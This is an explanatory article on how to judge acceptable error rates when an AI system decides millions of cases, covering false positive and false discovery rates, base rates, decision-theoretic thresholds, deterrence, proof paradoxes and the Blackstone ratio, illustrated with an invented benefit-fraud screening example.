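# Acceptable error rates for AI decisions applied across vast numbers of cases

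## What an error rate measures when one policy decides millions of cases

An acceptable error rate is the share of wrong decisions that the people responsible for a decision procedure are prepared to tolerate. Criminal law and medicine have long faced the question of how many errors to accept, because every workable test makes some mistakes. Governments and companies now face it in a new form as they use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to score loan applications, faces in a crowd or defendants awaiting trial, and then to recommend or take action. A single system may decide millions of cases under one rule, so an error rate that sounds negligible as a percentage can wrong as many people as live in a small city.

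In an invented example, a welfare agency uses an AI system to screen 10 million benefit claims for fraud. One claim in a hundred is fraudulent. The system catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. Whether it is accurate enough to use depends on which error rate is meant, since the system's error rates range from 0.1% to more than 50%.

### The four outcomes

A yes-or-no decision can turn out in four ways. If the system flags a fraudulent claim, the result is a true positive; if it leaves an honest claim alone, a true negative. A false positive occurs when the system flags, or the agency otherwise acts against, someone whom it should have left alone. A false negative, or miss, occurs when the system leaves alone someone whom it should have flagged. For the 10 million claims the counts are these:

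| | System flags the claim | System leaves the claim alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 90,000 (true positives) | 10,000 (false negatives) | 100,000 |
| Honest claims | 99,000 (false positives) | 9,801,000 (true negatives) | 9,900,000 |
| Total | 189,000 | 9,811,000 | 10,000,000 |

"Positive" means only that the system reports finding what it was looking for, which is usually bad for the claimant. Some writers use the word the opposite way. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) takes the viewpoint of the person affected by the decision, so an honest claimant who loses a benefit would count there as a false negative.

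The base rate is the share of all cases in which the thing looked for is present, here 1%. The threshold is the probability above which the policy acts against a case. Screening systems usually produce a score for each case, and the operator chooses the score at which a case is flagged. London's Metropolitan Police does this for live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Its *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists a minimum setting of 0.64 for many deployments. This setting works as a threshold, although a face-match score is not a probability of guilt. Raising it reduces the number of innocent people flagged but increases the number of wanted people missed.

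The table also depends on each claim being either fraudulent or honest, and on someone being able, in principle, to find out which. Often the decision-maker has only a substitute for the truth, and an error rate measured against it is distorted by any flaws in the substitute. Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), in *Fair-Enough AI*, give the example of drink-driving, where the offence depends on impairment while the equipment measures alcohol in breath or blood, a close but imperfect substitute.

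### Several error rates for one system

Most confusion about error rates comes from the denominator. For example, 99,000 false positives look trivial as 1% of 9.9 million honest claims but alarming as about 52% of 189,000 flagged claims.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate: wrong decisions as a share of all cases | 109,000 ÷ 10,000,000 | 1.09% |
| False positive rate: share of honest claims that the system flags | 99,000 ÷ 9,900,000 | 1% |
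| False negative rate: share of fraudulent claims that the system misses | 10,000 ÷ 100,000 | 10% |
| False discovery rate: share of flagged claims that are honest | 99,000 ÷ 189,000 | 52% |
| False omission rate: share of unflagged claims that are fraudulent | 10,000 ÷ 9,811,000 | 0.1% |

*Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) uses fraudulent claims to explain the false discovery and false omission rates. These measure how often the system was wrong among the claims it flagged and among those it cleared. The false positive and false negative rates measure how often it was wrong among honest claims and among fraudulent ones. An honest claimant who wants to know her chance of being flagged needs the false positive rate, 1%. An official reviewing a flagged claim needs the false discovery rate, which shows that the claim is more likely honest than not.

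The counts also give an error ratio, the number of false negatives for each false positive, of about 0.1. The system wrongly treats roughly ten honest claimants as fraudsters for each fraudster it misses. Blackstone's ratio, the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, favors the opposite balance.

Of all these figures the overall error rate is the easiest to quote and probably the least useful. *ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence* (2021), a statistical treatment of how to assess classifiers, writes it as an average of the two basic error rates, with the base rate as the weight:

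overall error rate = base rate × false negative rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

The overall error rate for the benefit claims is 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 1%, or 1.09%. When the target is rare, misses contribute little to the overall rate. A system that flagged nobody would miss every fraudulent claim but have an overall error rate of 1%, lower than that of the agency's software.

Two accurate error rates for the same police system can differ greatly. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports a "false alert rate" of 0.0003%, or ten false alerts in more than three million faces scanned over a year. That is close to a false positive rate, since almost no one who walks past a camera is on the watchlist. Police Professional's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* gives the total number of alerts for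 the same period as 2,077. Dividing the ten false alerts by that total gives a false discovery rate of about 0.5%, which is still low but more than a thousand times the published figure.

The British Transport Police then tried the technology at London railway stations. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a note from the anti-surveillance campaign group Big Brother Watch, reports that the cameras scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false. That is again an error rate of 0.0003% per face scanned, but 100% of alerts were wrong. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) gives a later total of more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the system. One alert is far too few to estimate a false discovery rate, but it shows that even a very low per-face error rate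 doesn't establish whether an alert is likely to be correct.

"Accuracy" is also ambiguous. The European Union requires automated checks of air passengers' booking records to find terrorists and other serious offenders. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025) cites an estimate that 99.9% accuracy would still mean 500,000 false positives a year. That estimate holds only if "accuracy" means a false positive rate of 0.1%, applied to some 500 million passengers. If it means the share of all passengers classified correctly, a system that never flagged anyone would also reach 99.9%, provided that fewer than one passenger in a thousand was an offender. Under the EU directive, the criteria used in the checks should keep the number of innocent people wrongly identified "to a minimum", but the directive does not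 specify an acceptable number or share, or which group the share should be calculated from.

So a requirement that an AI system have "an error rate below 2%" is ambiguous. The benefit system meets it if the rate is measured across all decisions or across honest claimants, but fails badly if it is measured across flags.

### Why rare targets produce so many false flags

A system that is right about 99% of honest people and 90% of dishonest ones will still be wrong about most of the people it flags if the honest group is 99 times as large. Out of 10,000 people, it would flag 99 of the 9,900 who are honest and 90 of the 100 who are dishonest.

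Statisticians measure the strength of a flag by its likelihood ratio, which is the chance that the system flags a true case divided by the chance that it flags an innocent one. For the benefit system this is 90% ÷ 1%, or 90. Before any screening, the odds that a given claim is fraudulent are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies those odds by 90, giving 90 to 99, so the probability of fraud rises from 1% to about 48%. The flag is strong evidence, but fraud is so rare that a flagged claim is still slightly more likely to be innocent than fraudulent.

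The same software would produce a very different share of false flags at a different base rate. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, about 9% of flags would be false, but if only 0.1% were, about 92% would be. Judging a flag by the quality of the test alone, without considering how rare the target is, is called the base rate fallacy.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, turns this arithmetic into a requirement that any screening tool must meet. Let π be the base rate and α the share of flags that one wants to be correct. Then

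likelihood ratio ≥ α/(1 − α) × (1 − π)/π

If half the flags are to be correct, the first factor equals 1, and the required ratio is the number of innocent cases for each true one. That ratio is 9 at a base rate of 10%, about 32 at 3%, and 99 at 1%. The benefit system's ratio of 90 falls just short of 99. For nine flags in ten to be correct at a 1% base rate, the ratio would have to be 891. The bound follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, and it applies to human judgment as much as to a neural network.

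Pollanen, a mathematician, applies the bound to the tools that American courts use to assess more than a million defendants a year before trial. Some tools label a defendant "high risk" for violence, and the label can influence whether a judge detains him. In most places, only 2% to 5% of released defendants are arrested for a violent felony before their trial. At a rate of 3%, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 for its label to be correct even half the time, and Pollanen estimates that the tools in use have ratios between 2 and 6.

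Two kinds of evidence support that range. The first is a calculation from public records of 4,743 people in Broward County, Florida, whom the COMPAS tool had scored. COMPAS flagged 39.6% of those who went on to reoffend violently and 9.2% of those who did not, a likelihood ratio of 4.3. Only 47% of the flags were correct, even though the definition of violence was broad and the base rate was high, at 17.3%. With the same ratio and a base rate of 3%, about 12% of flags would be correct. The second kind is indirect. Most published evaluations report how accurately a tool ranks people by risk, and the modest accuracy they report generally corresponds to likelihood ratios below 5.

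One county's data cannot represent every tool in the country, and the 12% is a projection. The base rates may also be too low, because they come from defendants whom judges chose to release, and those detained may be more dangerous. Pollanen replies that doubling the rate from 3% to 6% would still leave the required ratio at about 16. This reply seems good enough, because the gap is so wide that moderate errors in the inputs do not close it. Rescaling the scores without changing people's order does not help either, because it separates the violent from the harmless no better than before. A higher threshold could make the flags more reliable, but the tool would then miss most of the people it is meant to find.

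This problem is specific to rare outcomes. Between 20% and 30% of released defendants are arrested again for something, and when an outcome is that common, a ratio between about 2 and 4 is enough to make half the flags correct. Some existing tools achieve this, so the ratio of 90 assumed for the invented benefit system is generous by comparison. If a tool with a ratio of 4 screened for something that only 1% of people have done, about 96% of its flags would be wrong.

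### A policy and a run of separate judgments

A caseworker who examines one claim is trying to get it right. If she fails, she has made a mistake that she did not intend and could not have identified beforehand. But the agency that switches on the screening system knows before the first claim arrives that the system will flag about 99,000 honest people, even though it doesn't know who they will be.

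That number is fairly predictable. If every honest claim had the same independent 1% risk of a false positive, the total would fall between about 98,400 and 99,600 in 19 runs out of 20. Correlated errors, which occur together because the decisions share a model, data source or rule, would widen that range. The agency can also make a rough forecast before using the system, since developers normally have test data for trying it.

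Improving the system reduces the number of innocent people it flags, but getting that number to zero is hard. When a policy has a chance q of flagging each of n innocent people, the chance that it flags at least one of them is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If engineers made the benefit system ten thousand times better, so that it flagged one honest claim in a million, it would still flag about ten honest people. The chance that it would flag none is about one in 20,000.

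Intuition is a poor guide to error rates at this scale, as an example in Pollanen's *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows. A surveillance system watches 1,000 attributes of each person, such as places visited or payments made, and flags anyone who matches suspicious patterns on 15 of them. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching on any one attribute. The chance of matching on 15 attributes named beforehand is about 3 in 10³⁵, which makes the system seem perfectly safe. But any 15 of the 1,000 can trigger a flag, and an innocent person matches on five on average. The chance of reaching 15 is therefore 0.0226%, which means about 226 false alerts in a city of a million innocent people. Pollanen calls a system unreliable once it is nearly certain to flag at least one innocent person. Almost any procedure applied to millions of people, including a court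 system, is unreliable by that definition, so the result shows that some people will be wronged but not how many are too many.

The agency both foresees and chooses the number. Someone sets the threshold, and a different setting would have produced fewer false positives and more misses, or the reverse. Keeping the supplier's setting is also a choice. Bambauer and Zarsky argue that developers should make such trade-offs as deliberately as the context allows.

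A policy also repeats its mistakes, because it applies the same rule to every case. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives a simplified example in which 80% of the people in a certain postcode pay their bills late, so a lender refuses loans to everyone who lives there. The lender also turns away the 20% who pay on time, and will do so again for the same reason if they reapply. If a hundred loan officers made the decisions instead, some of those applicants might find a sympathetic one.

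The contrast between human and automated decisions can be overstated. Bambauer and Zarsky point out that anyone who sorts people relies on some rule for weighing indirect signs, and that humans merely follow theirs less consistently. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes findings that simple decision trees using a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. If so, the judges in a courthouse may already be applying something like a policy, with an error rate that nobody has written down. Replacing them with software would make the rule explicit and apply it to everyone at once, so whoever adopted it could no longer describe its mistakes as accidents.

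The 99,000 false positives and 10,000 misses are a forecast that the benefit agency can accept, change or refuse. To decide, it needs to know how much harm each kind of mistake does, how much worse it is to accuse an honest claimant than to pay a dishonest one, and where the threshold should be as a result. It also has to judge whether many small harms add up to a large one, and whether it can justify a rule that was certain to harm someone to the people it harmed. It needs to find out whether the same claimants are flagged every year, how well human caseworkers would have done, how many errors never come to light, and how many are corrected on appeal. Somebody must also have the authority to set a limit and enforce it.

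## Turning the costs of each error into a threshold for acting

The benefit agency can choose its threshold using decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty. It puts a value on each of the four outcomes and acts against a claim only when acting has the better expected result. John Kaplan, an American law professor, applied this method to legal proof in 1968 to work out how sure jurors should be before they convict. According to *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025), Alan Cullison independently published a similar analysis a year later.

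### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a particular claim is fraudulent, and let U stand for the value, or "utility", of an outcome. If the agency acts, it gets a true positive with probability p and a false positive with probability 1 − p. If it leaves the claim alone, it gets a false negative with probability p and a true negative with probability 1 − p. Acting is better when

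p × U_TP + (1 − p) × U_FP > p × U_FN + (1 − p) × U_TN

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > (U_TN − U_FP) / [(U_TN − U_FP) + (U_TP − U_FN)]

The two differences in the formula are the costs of the two errors. U_TN − U_FP is how much worse it is to act against an honest claimant than to leave her alone, and U_TP − U_FN is how much worse it is to miss a fraudster than to catch him. The cost ratio, c, is the first cost divided by the second. The threshold is c ÷ (c + 1), so a ratio of 10 gives 10/11, or about 0.91. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Session 13 Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* give Kaplan's own version as P > 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the cost of acquitting a guilty person and Di the cost of convicting an innocent one. This is the same threshold, with c = Di/Dg.

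| Cost ratio | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed if 1% of claims are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 9.9 |
| 1 | 50% | 99 |
| 3 | 75% | 297 |
| 10 | 91% | 990 |
| 100 | 99% | 9,900 |

Some legal scholars read the law's standards of proof as thresholds of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), they take the usual civil standard ("preponderance of the evidence") to require a probability above 0.5, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to require about 0.95.

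The threshold for acting on a flag depends on what the agency does to the people it flags. The benefit system's flag has a likelihood ratio of 90, below the 99 needed when the two errors are equally bad. If the agency stops payments because of a flag alone, it does more harm than good unless wrongly stopping an honest claimant's money is less bad than missing a fraudster. But if it only sends a letter asking for payslips, a mistake does the claimant little harm, so the cost ratio might be 0.1 and the flag is easily strong enough.

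The 48% chance of fraud is an average over all flagged claims. If the software gives each claim its own probability, the agency can apply the threshold to each one, and some flagged claims might pass even a 91% threshold. This works only if the probabilities are accurate. For example, about 90% of the claims scored at 0.9 must be fraudulent.

Kaplan's version uses only the costs of errors, which is safe as long as people measure each error against the right decision for the same person, but often they don't. Jellema takes an example from the legal scholar Erik Lillquist, who valued a true acquittal at 0, a true conviction at 1, a false acquittal at −1 and a false conviction at −10. Acquitting a guilty defendant is therefore 2 points worse than convicting them, and convicting an innocent defendant is 10 points worse than acquitting them. This gives a cost ratio of 5 and a threshold of 0.83.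 Comparing only the values of the two errors, −10 and −1, would wrongly give a ratio of 10 and a threshold of 0.91.

Subtracting 10 from all four of Lillquist's values would leave the threshold at 0.83, but the two errors would then have values of −11 and −20, so one would no longer look even twice as bad as the other. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, compares this to temperature, where a ratio of two readings is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, which utility lacks. Jellema cites a survey of proposals that all treated a false conviction as ten times worse than a false acquittal but valued correct outcomes differently. Their thresholds ranged from 55% to 95%. Calling one error ten times worse than the other therefore does little to fix the threshold unless the author also states what outcome each error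 is being compared with.

### Why a cost ratio is not an error ratio

DeKay showed that the same threshold for conviction can produce any ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, depending on how well the court tells guilty from innocent defendants and on how many defendants are guilty. Blackstone's ratio sounds like an error ratio, so the threshold of 0.91 that many lawyers have derived from it need not produce the ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction that they expected.

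Suppose a system gives 100,000 people an accurate 0.95 probability of guilt and another million an accurate 0.05. With a threshold of 0.91, it acts against everyone in the first group, 5% of whom are innocent, and so produces 5,000 false positives. It doesn't act against the million, 5% of whom are guilty, and so misses 50,000 people. The error ratio is 10 misses per false positive, which matches Blackstone's. Now suppose the million score 0.001 instead. The system makes the same decisions and the same 5,000 false positives, but misses only 1,000 guilty people. The error ratio falls to 0.2, even though the threshold and the importance placed on protecting the innocent are unchanged.

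An official who insisted on an error ratio of 10 in the second case would have to release about 33,800 people who were each 95% likely to be guilty. About 1,700 of them would be innocent and 32,100 guilty. That is 19 more misses for each false positive avoided, though she considers a false positive only ten times as bad as a miss. DeKay concludes that it is a mistake to want a particular error ratio, and the example supports this conclusion.

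A threshold does limit the false discovery rate. If the probabilities are accurate and the system acts only above 0.91, we can expect at most 9% of the people it acts against to be innocent. The threshold doesn't limit the number of misses in the same way. Someone who only wanted the fewest errors overall would set the threshold at 0.5, however the scores were distributed, because that means choosing the more likely answer in every case.

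Cullerne Bown (2018), in *The Criminal Justice System as a Problem in Binary Classification*, agrees with DeKay but would drop probabilities and rank whole policies by their counts of right and wrong decisions, using a measure from research on search engines. In his invented example, policy X convicts 560 guilty people and 385 innocent ones, while policy Y, applied to the same defendants, convicts 288 guilty and 101 innocent. He argues that the law has no rule for choosing between them, but Kaplan's approach supplies one. Moving from X to Y spares 284 innocent people and frees 272 guilty ones, so Y is better as long as a wrongful conviction is at least as bad as a wrongful acquittal. This comparison requires a cost ratio and the error counts, but no target for the error ratio.

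### What changes when the policy is large

In Kaplan's formula, the best threshold does not depend on the number of cases. Deciding ten million claims instead of one multiplies the expected costs of acting and of not acting by the same amount, so the best threshold stays the same. This holds only if costs add up linearly, with the hundred-thousandth false positive doing as much harm as the first, which may not be true. If 99,000 people appeal at once, each waits longer for money they are owed, so the cost of a false positive rises with the number of false positives. A policy applied to more claims would then need a higher threshold.

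Volume has a much bigger effect on how accurate the system ought to be. Suppose engineers can halve the benefit system's false positive rate, from 1% to 0.5%, while it still catches 90% of fraud. With 9.9 million honest claims, the system would wrongly flag 49,500 fewer people, and the share of flags that are correct would rise from 48% to about 65%. If each false positive does $200 of harm (an arbitrary figure), the improvement is worth $9.9 million. For a small agency with 10,000 claims and the same fraud rate, about 50 fewer people would be wrongly flagged, and the improvement would be worth $9,900. If the improvement costs $1 million, it is worthwhile for the large agency but not for the small one, and the break-even point is about a million claims.

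More generally, let s be the amount spent on accuracy, N the number of cases and L(s) the expected harm from errors in each case. The total cost is

s + N × L(s)

and the operator should keep spending until one more dollar reduces the harm per case by only 1/N dollars. For ten million claims, that is a hundred-thousandth of a cent. So a large policy should have a lower error rate than a small one doing the same job, and "no worse than other agencies" is a weak defense for a system that decides ten million claims. The argument covers costs that the operator pays once, such as better training data or a longer trial before launch. It does not cover a phone call to every claimant, because the cost of the calls grows with the number of claims just as their benefit does.

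### Deterrence and the chilling of innocent conduct

Kaplan's rule takes the cases as given, but people may change what they do once they know how much evidence it takes to punish them. Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar and economist at Harvard, argues that the usual approach to standards of proof gets this wrong. In *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012), he points out that a lower threshold deters more harmful acts but also "chills" innocent ones. A retailer may avoid a price cut because it could look like an attempt to drive out a rival, and a doctor may turn away high-risk patients for fear of being blamed when treatment fails. In the benefit example, honest people who don't claim because they fear being accused of fraud are missing from the 9.9 million honest claims, so no error rate counts them.

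In *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow, 2013), he replaces the fixed probability with a test of how strong the evidence is:

likelihood ratio > (Chilled × Loss) / (Deterred × Gain)

Gain is the benefit to society when someone decides against a harmful act, and Loss is the cost when someone gives up an innocent one. Deterred and Chilled measure how many people give up harmful and innocent acts, respectively, as the risk of punishment rises. To derive the rule, Kaplow imagines slightly lowering the required strength of evidence, so that courts punish some additional cases. If guilty people often produce the kind of evidence found in those cases and innocent people rarely do, the change deters a lot of harm and chills little innocent conduct. The law should keep lowering the requirement until the loss from additional chilling equals the gain from additional deterrence.

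Kaplan's rule, written in the same form, compares the likelihood ratio with the cost ratio multiplied by the odds of innocence before any evidence. Kaplow's rule omits those odds, so the base rate has no direct role, and the rule can favor penalizing people who are probably honest. Suppose that stricter treatment deters two honest claimants for each fraudster, and that losing an honest claim is five times as bad as preventing a fraudulent one is good. The agency should then penalize a claimant whenever the evidence has a likelihood ratio above 10. But with a base rate of 1%, a claimant who only just meets that test has a 9% chance of being a fraudster.

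Few people would call that just. The simple version of Kaplow's rule counts only a wrongful penalty's effect on behavior, not the injury to the person penalized. In his 2012 paper, Kaplow adds the social harm of wrongful penalties but finds that it doesn't clearly raise or lower the best threshold. A higher threshold makes each innocent person less likely to be penalized, but it also encourages more people to do things that can attract a penalty, so the number of innocent people punished can rise. That seems unlikely for the benefit agency, since if it halved its false positive rate, honest claims would have to more than double for that number to rise. Chilled is also hard to estimate. An agency can estimate the base rate by auditing a random sample of claims, but to estimate Chilled it would have to find people who never applied.

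Kaplow accepts a rule like Kaplan's where a decision only governs future conduct, as when a regulator licenses a driver or approves a drug. The regulator is trying to prevent harm, so the decision should depend on how likely the harm is and how bad each mistake would be. Many AI decisions are of this type, such as whether a bank should hold a suspicious payment. Screening benefit claims is only partly of this type, because it discourages fraud as well as preventing wrong payments.

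A flag often only opens an investigation, and Kaplow has a separate rule for that stage. It also counts the burden of investigating, some of which falls on innocent people who are later cleared. Base rates matter again because they determine how many innocent and guilty people the investigators will face. A more burdensome inquiry needs stronger evidence, so a weak suspicion may justify looking up one bank record, but even a stronger one may not justify months of interviews.

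### Setting the costs for future crimes

Jellema applies Kaplan's approach to people who might commit a crime in future. In his fictional example, a court can send repeat violent offenders to a treatment facility for up to two years if they are dangerous enough. He first assumes that missing a dangerous person is ten times as bad as detaining a harmless one, and gives a false negative a value of −1, a false positive −0.1, a true positive −0.05 and a true negative 0. With these values, the threshold for detention is about a 10% probability that the person is dangerous.

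Jellema rejects this threshold as far too low and revises the values behind it. The ten-to-one figure came from comparing a killing with three days' detention, but the facility holds people for up to two years and much violence is less serious than killing. He therefore changes the value of a false positive to −0.7 and that of a true positive to −0.35, which gives a threshold of about 52%. He finds this reasonable, and the law in his example expresses it as "likely".

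Jellema calls this back-and-forth a search for "reflective equilibrium", a philosophical method of adjusting principles and judgments about particular cases until they agree. It tests whether beliefs are consistent more than whether they are correct. He already believed that 10% was too low when he looked for the faulty assumption, and someone comfortable with 10% might never have looked. Still, the person who sets the threshold this way has to commit to values that other people can challenge.

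The values can also go wrong if a decision-maker adjusts them to the person being judged. *The Uncertainty of Proof* (Ligertwood), an Australian article from 1976, gives the example of an unemployed man with a criminal record and no family to support, who is charged with burglary after a spate of break-ins. A jury following Kaplan might decide that wrongly convicting him would do little harm and wrongly acquitting him a great deal, and then convict on slight evidence. Ligertwood replies that criminal law requires the same degree of proof whatever the consequences. Kaplan himself seems to have been unsure. According to the notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he wanted to keep a defendant's record from jurors but tell them about mandatory sentences, though both affect the costs.

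The answer is to set the costs for each type of decision in advance and not adjust them for individual cases. The US Supreme Court said in *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), which DeKay quotes, that a standard of proof "necessarily must be calibrated in advance". This is easy for an AI policy, which needs a threshold before it decides its first case. But a designer could program the software to use a lower threshold for claimants whose suffering seems to matter less, and thousands of them would then suffer the injustice Ligertwood describes.

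### Whether a high probability is enough

The discussion so far has covered only how high the probability should be. Many philosophers think that no probability, however high, is enough by itself. They rely on examples called the proof paradoxes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes.

In the gatecrasher case, devised by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen in 1977, a rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. There are no tickets and no witnesses. Each spectator is 50.1% likely to have got in without paying, which exceeds the civil standard of proof of 50%. Yet it would be odd if the organizers could sue a spectator and win on that figure alone. If they could, they could sue all 1,000 and win every case, including those against the 499 who paid.

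A higher threshold doesn't remove the problem. In another example, from 1979, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard join in killing a guard, and nobody knows which prisoner took no part. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, but convicting any of them on that basis seems wrong. An AI policy could easily raise the same problem. If 95% of the claims filed through one agent were fraudulent, a benefit agency with a threshold of 0.91 could refuse all of them unread.

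One explanation of the paradoxes is that the evidence isn't sensitive to the truth. Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the accusation been false. If a spectator had paid, an eyewitness would probably not have reported seeing her climb the fence, but the attendance figures would have been almost the same. Similarly, an AI score that relies on bank records of undeclared wages would have been lower if the claimant had been honest, but one that relies on her age and postcode would not, because those would have been the same either way. A flag based on postcode can still have a high likelihood ratio if fraudsters are concentrated in certain areas, so a high ratio doesn't show that the evidence depends on what each person did.

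Whether evidence is sensitive matters because verdicts based on bare statistics give people no extra reason to obey the law, as the legal scholar Christian Dahlman has argued. Someone who will be treated as a fraudster because of her postcode gains nothing by being honest. This is a problem even for those who, like Kaplow, care mainly about deterrence.

The philosopher Martin Smith offers a different explanation, based on what he calls normic support. Evidence gives an accusation normic support if, given that evidence, the accusation could not be false without some special explanation. If an eyewitness is wrong, there must be such an explanation, such as bad light or a lie. But if a spectator turns out to have paid, no special explanation is needed, because 499 people did. By this standard, a score built only on correlations could never justify a penalty, because even at 0.999, one person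 in a thousand would be innocent without any special explanation.

The two theories disagree about DNA "cold hits", in which the police identify a suspect only by searching a database for a profile that matches the crime scene. The match is sensitive, since an innocent person's DNA would almost certainly not have matched, but Smith treats it like the gatecrasher statistics. Some American appeals courts have accepted a cold hit as enough to convict, in one case on the basis that the chance of another source was one in a quintillion. A rule that rejects such a match but accepts a stranger's glimpse of a face at night seems hard to defend, so cold hits count against requiring normic support.

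An older explanation is that the law requires individualized evidence, meaning evidence about the particular person and not just a group she belongs to. This distinction is hard to draw because all evidence involves groups. A court that believes an eyewitness is relying on how often such witnesses are right. Giving an AI system more facts about a claimant only places her in a smaller group.

The boldest reply from defenders of probability is that the intuition behind the paradoxes is a bias. Eyewitnesses are often mistaken, and a court that prefers them to better statistics will make more errors. This argument is stronger when there are more cases, because across millions of them even slightly less accurate evidence means thousands more people are wronged. Courts also sometimes accept statistics. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a California court allowed women harmed by a drug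 to rely on each manufacturer's share of the market when nobody could tell whose pills had caused the harm.

Other defenders accept the intuition and try to explain it using probability. David Kaye argues that when a plaintiff offers only a statistic, the lack of better evidence is itself suspicious and should lower the probability that the claim is true. Critics answer that no better evidence exists in the gatecrasher and prisoner cases. A benefit agency, though, can usually get better evidence by asking for a payslip or ringing an employer, so if it relies on a score alone, it has chosen to do without that evidence.

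Another suggestion is that the probability should be resilient, meaning that one more fact should not lower it sharply. A 95% chance of fraud based on the agent who filed the claim might fall to almost nothing after a single payslip. A score can also depend on which group the analyst chooses. The gatecrasher belongs to the group of people at the rodeo, but perhaps also to the much more law-abiding group who have never trespassed. Critics reply that the same problem affects all evidence, and that some further fact might always change the probability. Both points are fair, but resilience is a matter of degree, and an agency can still ask how much a cheap check would be likely to change its mind.

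### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan (2022) raise a similar concern about AI in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*. They argue that a decision-maker should not presume that a rule suits a particular person just because it is accurate on average. Before using the rule to harm someone, the decision-maker must take care to rule out that the person is an exception. More serious harms require more care, while a quick look may be enough for a trivial decision. They compare this with the US Supreme Court's 1976 ruling that a court must consider the individual offender and the circumstances of the crime before imposing a death sentence.

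A person can be an exception because the data includes few people like them, because the model is too simple to capture their situation, or because conditions have changed since the developers collected the data. The system may also lack an important fact. For example, a university department that judges applicants only by degree subject and grades may turn down someone with excellent work experience.

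Cen and Raghavan show why giving the system more information about each person may not be enough. If a medical system makes predictions by finding earlier patients who resemble the new one, considering the patient's height and weight at every age will leave it with fewer matches, and so less evidence for its prediction. Some uncertainty also remains however much information there is. Their extreme example is a system that decides at birth whether to lock someone up for life because he might commit murder. Even with every fact available about the newborn, it should not make that decision, because so much of what will determine his behavior hasn't happened yet.

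Kaplan's rule would still protect the newborn, because when so much is unknown, an honest estimate of the probability of murder will be very low, and below any reasonable threshold. Cen and Raghavan want certainty to increase with the severity of harm, which is also close to what a cost ratio already does. Their proposal goes further by making the decision-maker responsible for checking that it is certain enough. A benefit agency may know that its system wrongly flags only 1% of honest claims and still know very little about whether it has wrongly flagged a particular claimant. A decision-maker can also violate the right without making a mistake. If a judge refuses bail because of a score, nobody can find out whether the defendant would have come back for trial, but we can still ask whether the judge had good enough grounds for treating him as a typical case.

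Checking for exceptions takes less work than it might seem, because the right protects people from harm and only the people the system flags face harm from its decisions. Spending 20 minutes on each of the 189,000 flagged benefit claims would take caseworkers 63,000 hours, or about 35 full-time staff for a year. Reading all ten million claims would take more than 50 times as long. Twenty minutes is enough to ask for a payslip and read it, though it may be too little before cutting off someone's only income.

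## Deciding how much worse a false accusation is than a missed offender

An often cited ratio for weighing false accusations against missed offenders comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Lawyers usually quote the maxim alone, but as *The Blackstone ratio, modified* (2025) notes, it comes from a discussion of evidentiary policy. Blackstone was urging caution about presumptive evidence, meaning facts from which a court infers guilt without direct proof. He then endorsed two rules from the seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale. A court should not convict a man of stealing an unknown person's goods merely because he won't explain how he got them, and it should not convict anyone of murder until the body is found. Hale knew of two cases in which someone was hanged for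 murder while the supposed victim was still alive.

The maxim was therefore a warning about indirect evidence, which a fraud-scoring system mostly relies on. Epps (2015) points out in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* that the maxim also dates from a time when death was the only penalty for many crimes.

Nobody seems to have derived the figure of ten from anything. *n Guilty Men* (Volokh, 1997), a half-comic history of the maxim, collects dozens of rival numbers. Hale preferred letting five guilty people escape to punishing one innocent person, while the fifteenth-century chief justice John Fortescue put the number at twenty, Benjamin Franklin at a hundred and the medieval Jewish jurist Maimonides at a thousand. American state courts have also differed widely, with five in Arkansas, ten in Georgia, 99 in New Mexico and 100 in Oklahoma. Treating a false accusation as five times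 worse than a missed offender means requiring an 83% probability of guilt, and treating it as a thousand times worse means requiring 99.9%.

Read literally, these numbers are minimums, so they do not conflict. Someone who thinks it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer believes that a false conviction is more than ten times as bad as a false acquittal, and might also believe it is more than a hundred times as bad. Volokh records many courts as holding a ratio of one because they said it was better for one guilty person to escape, but those courts meant that a false conviction was worse, without saying by how much.

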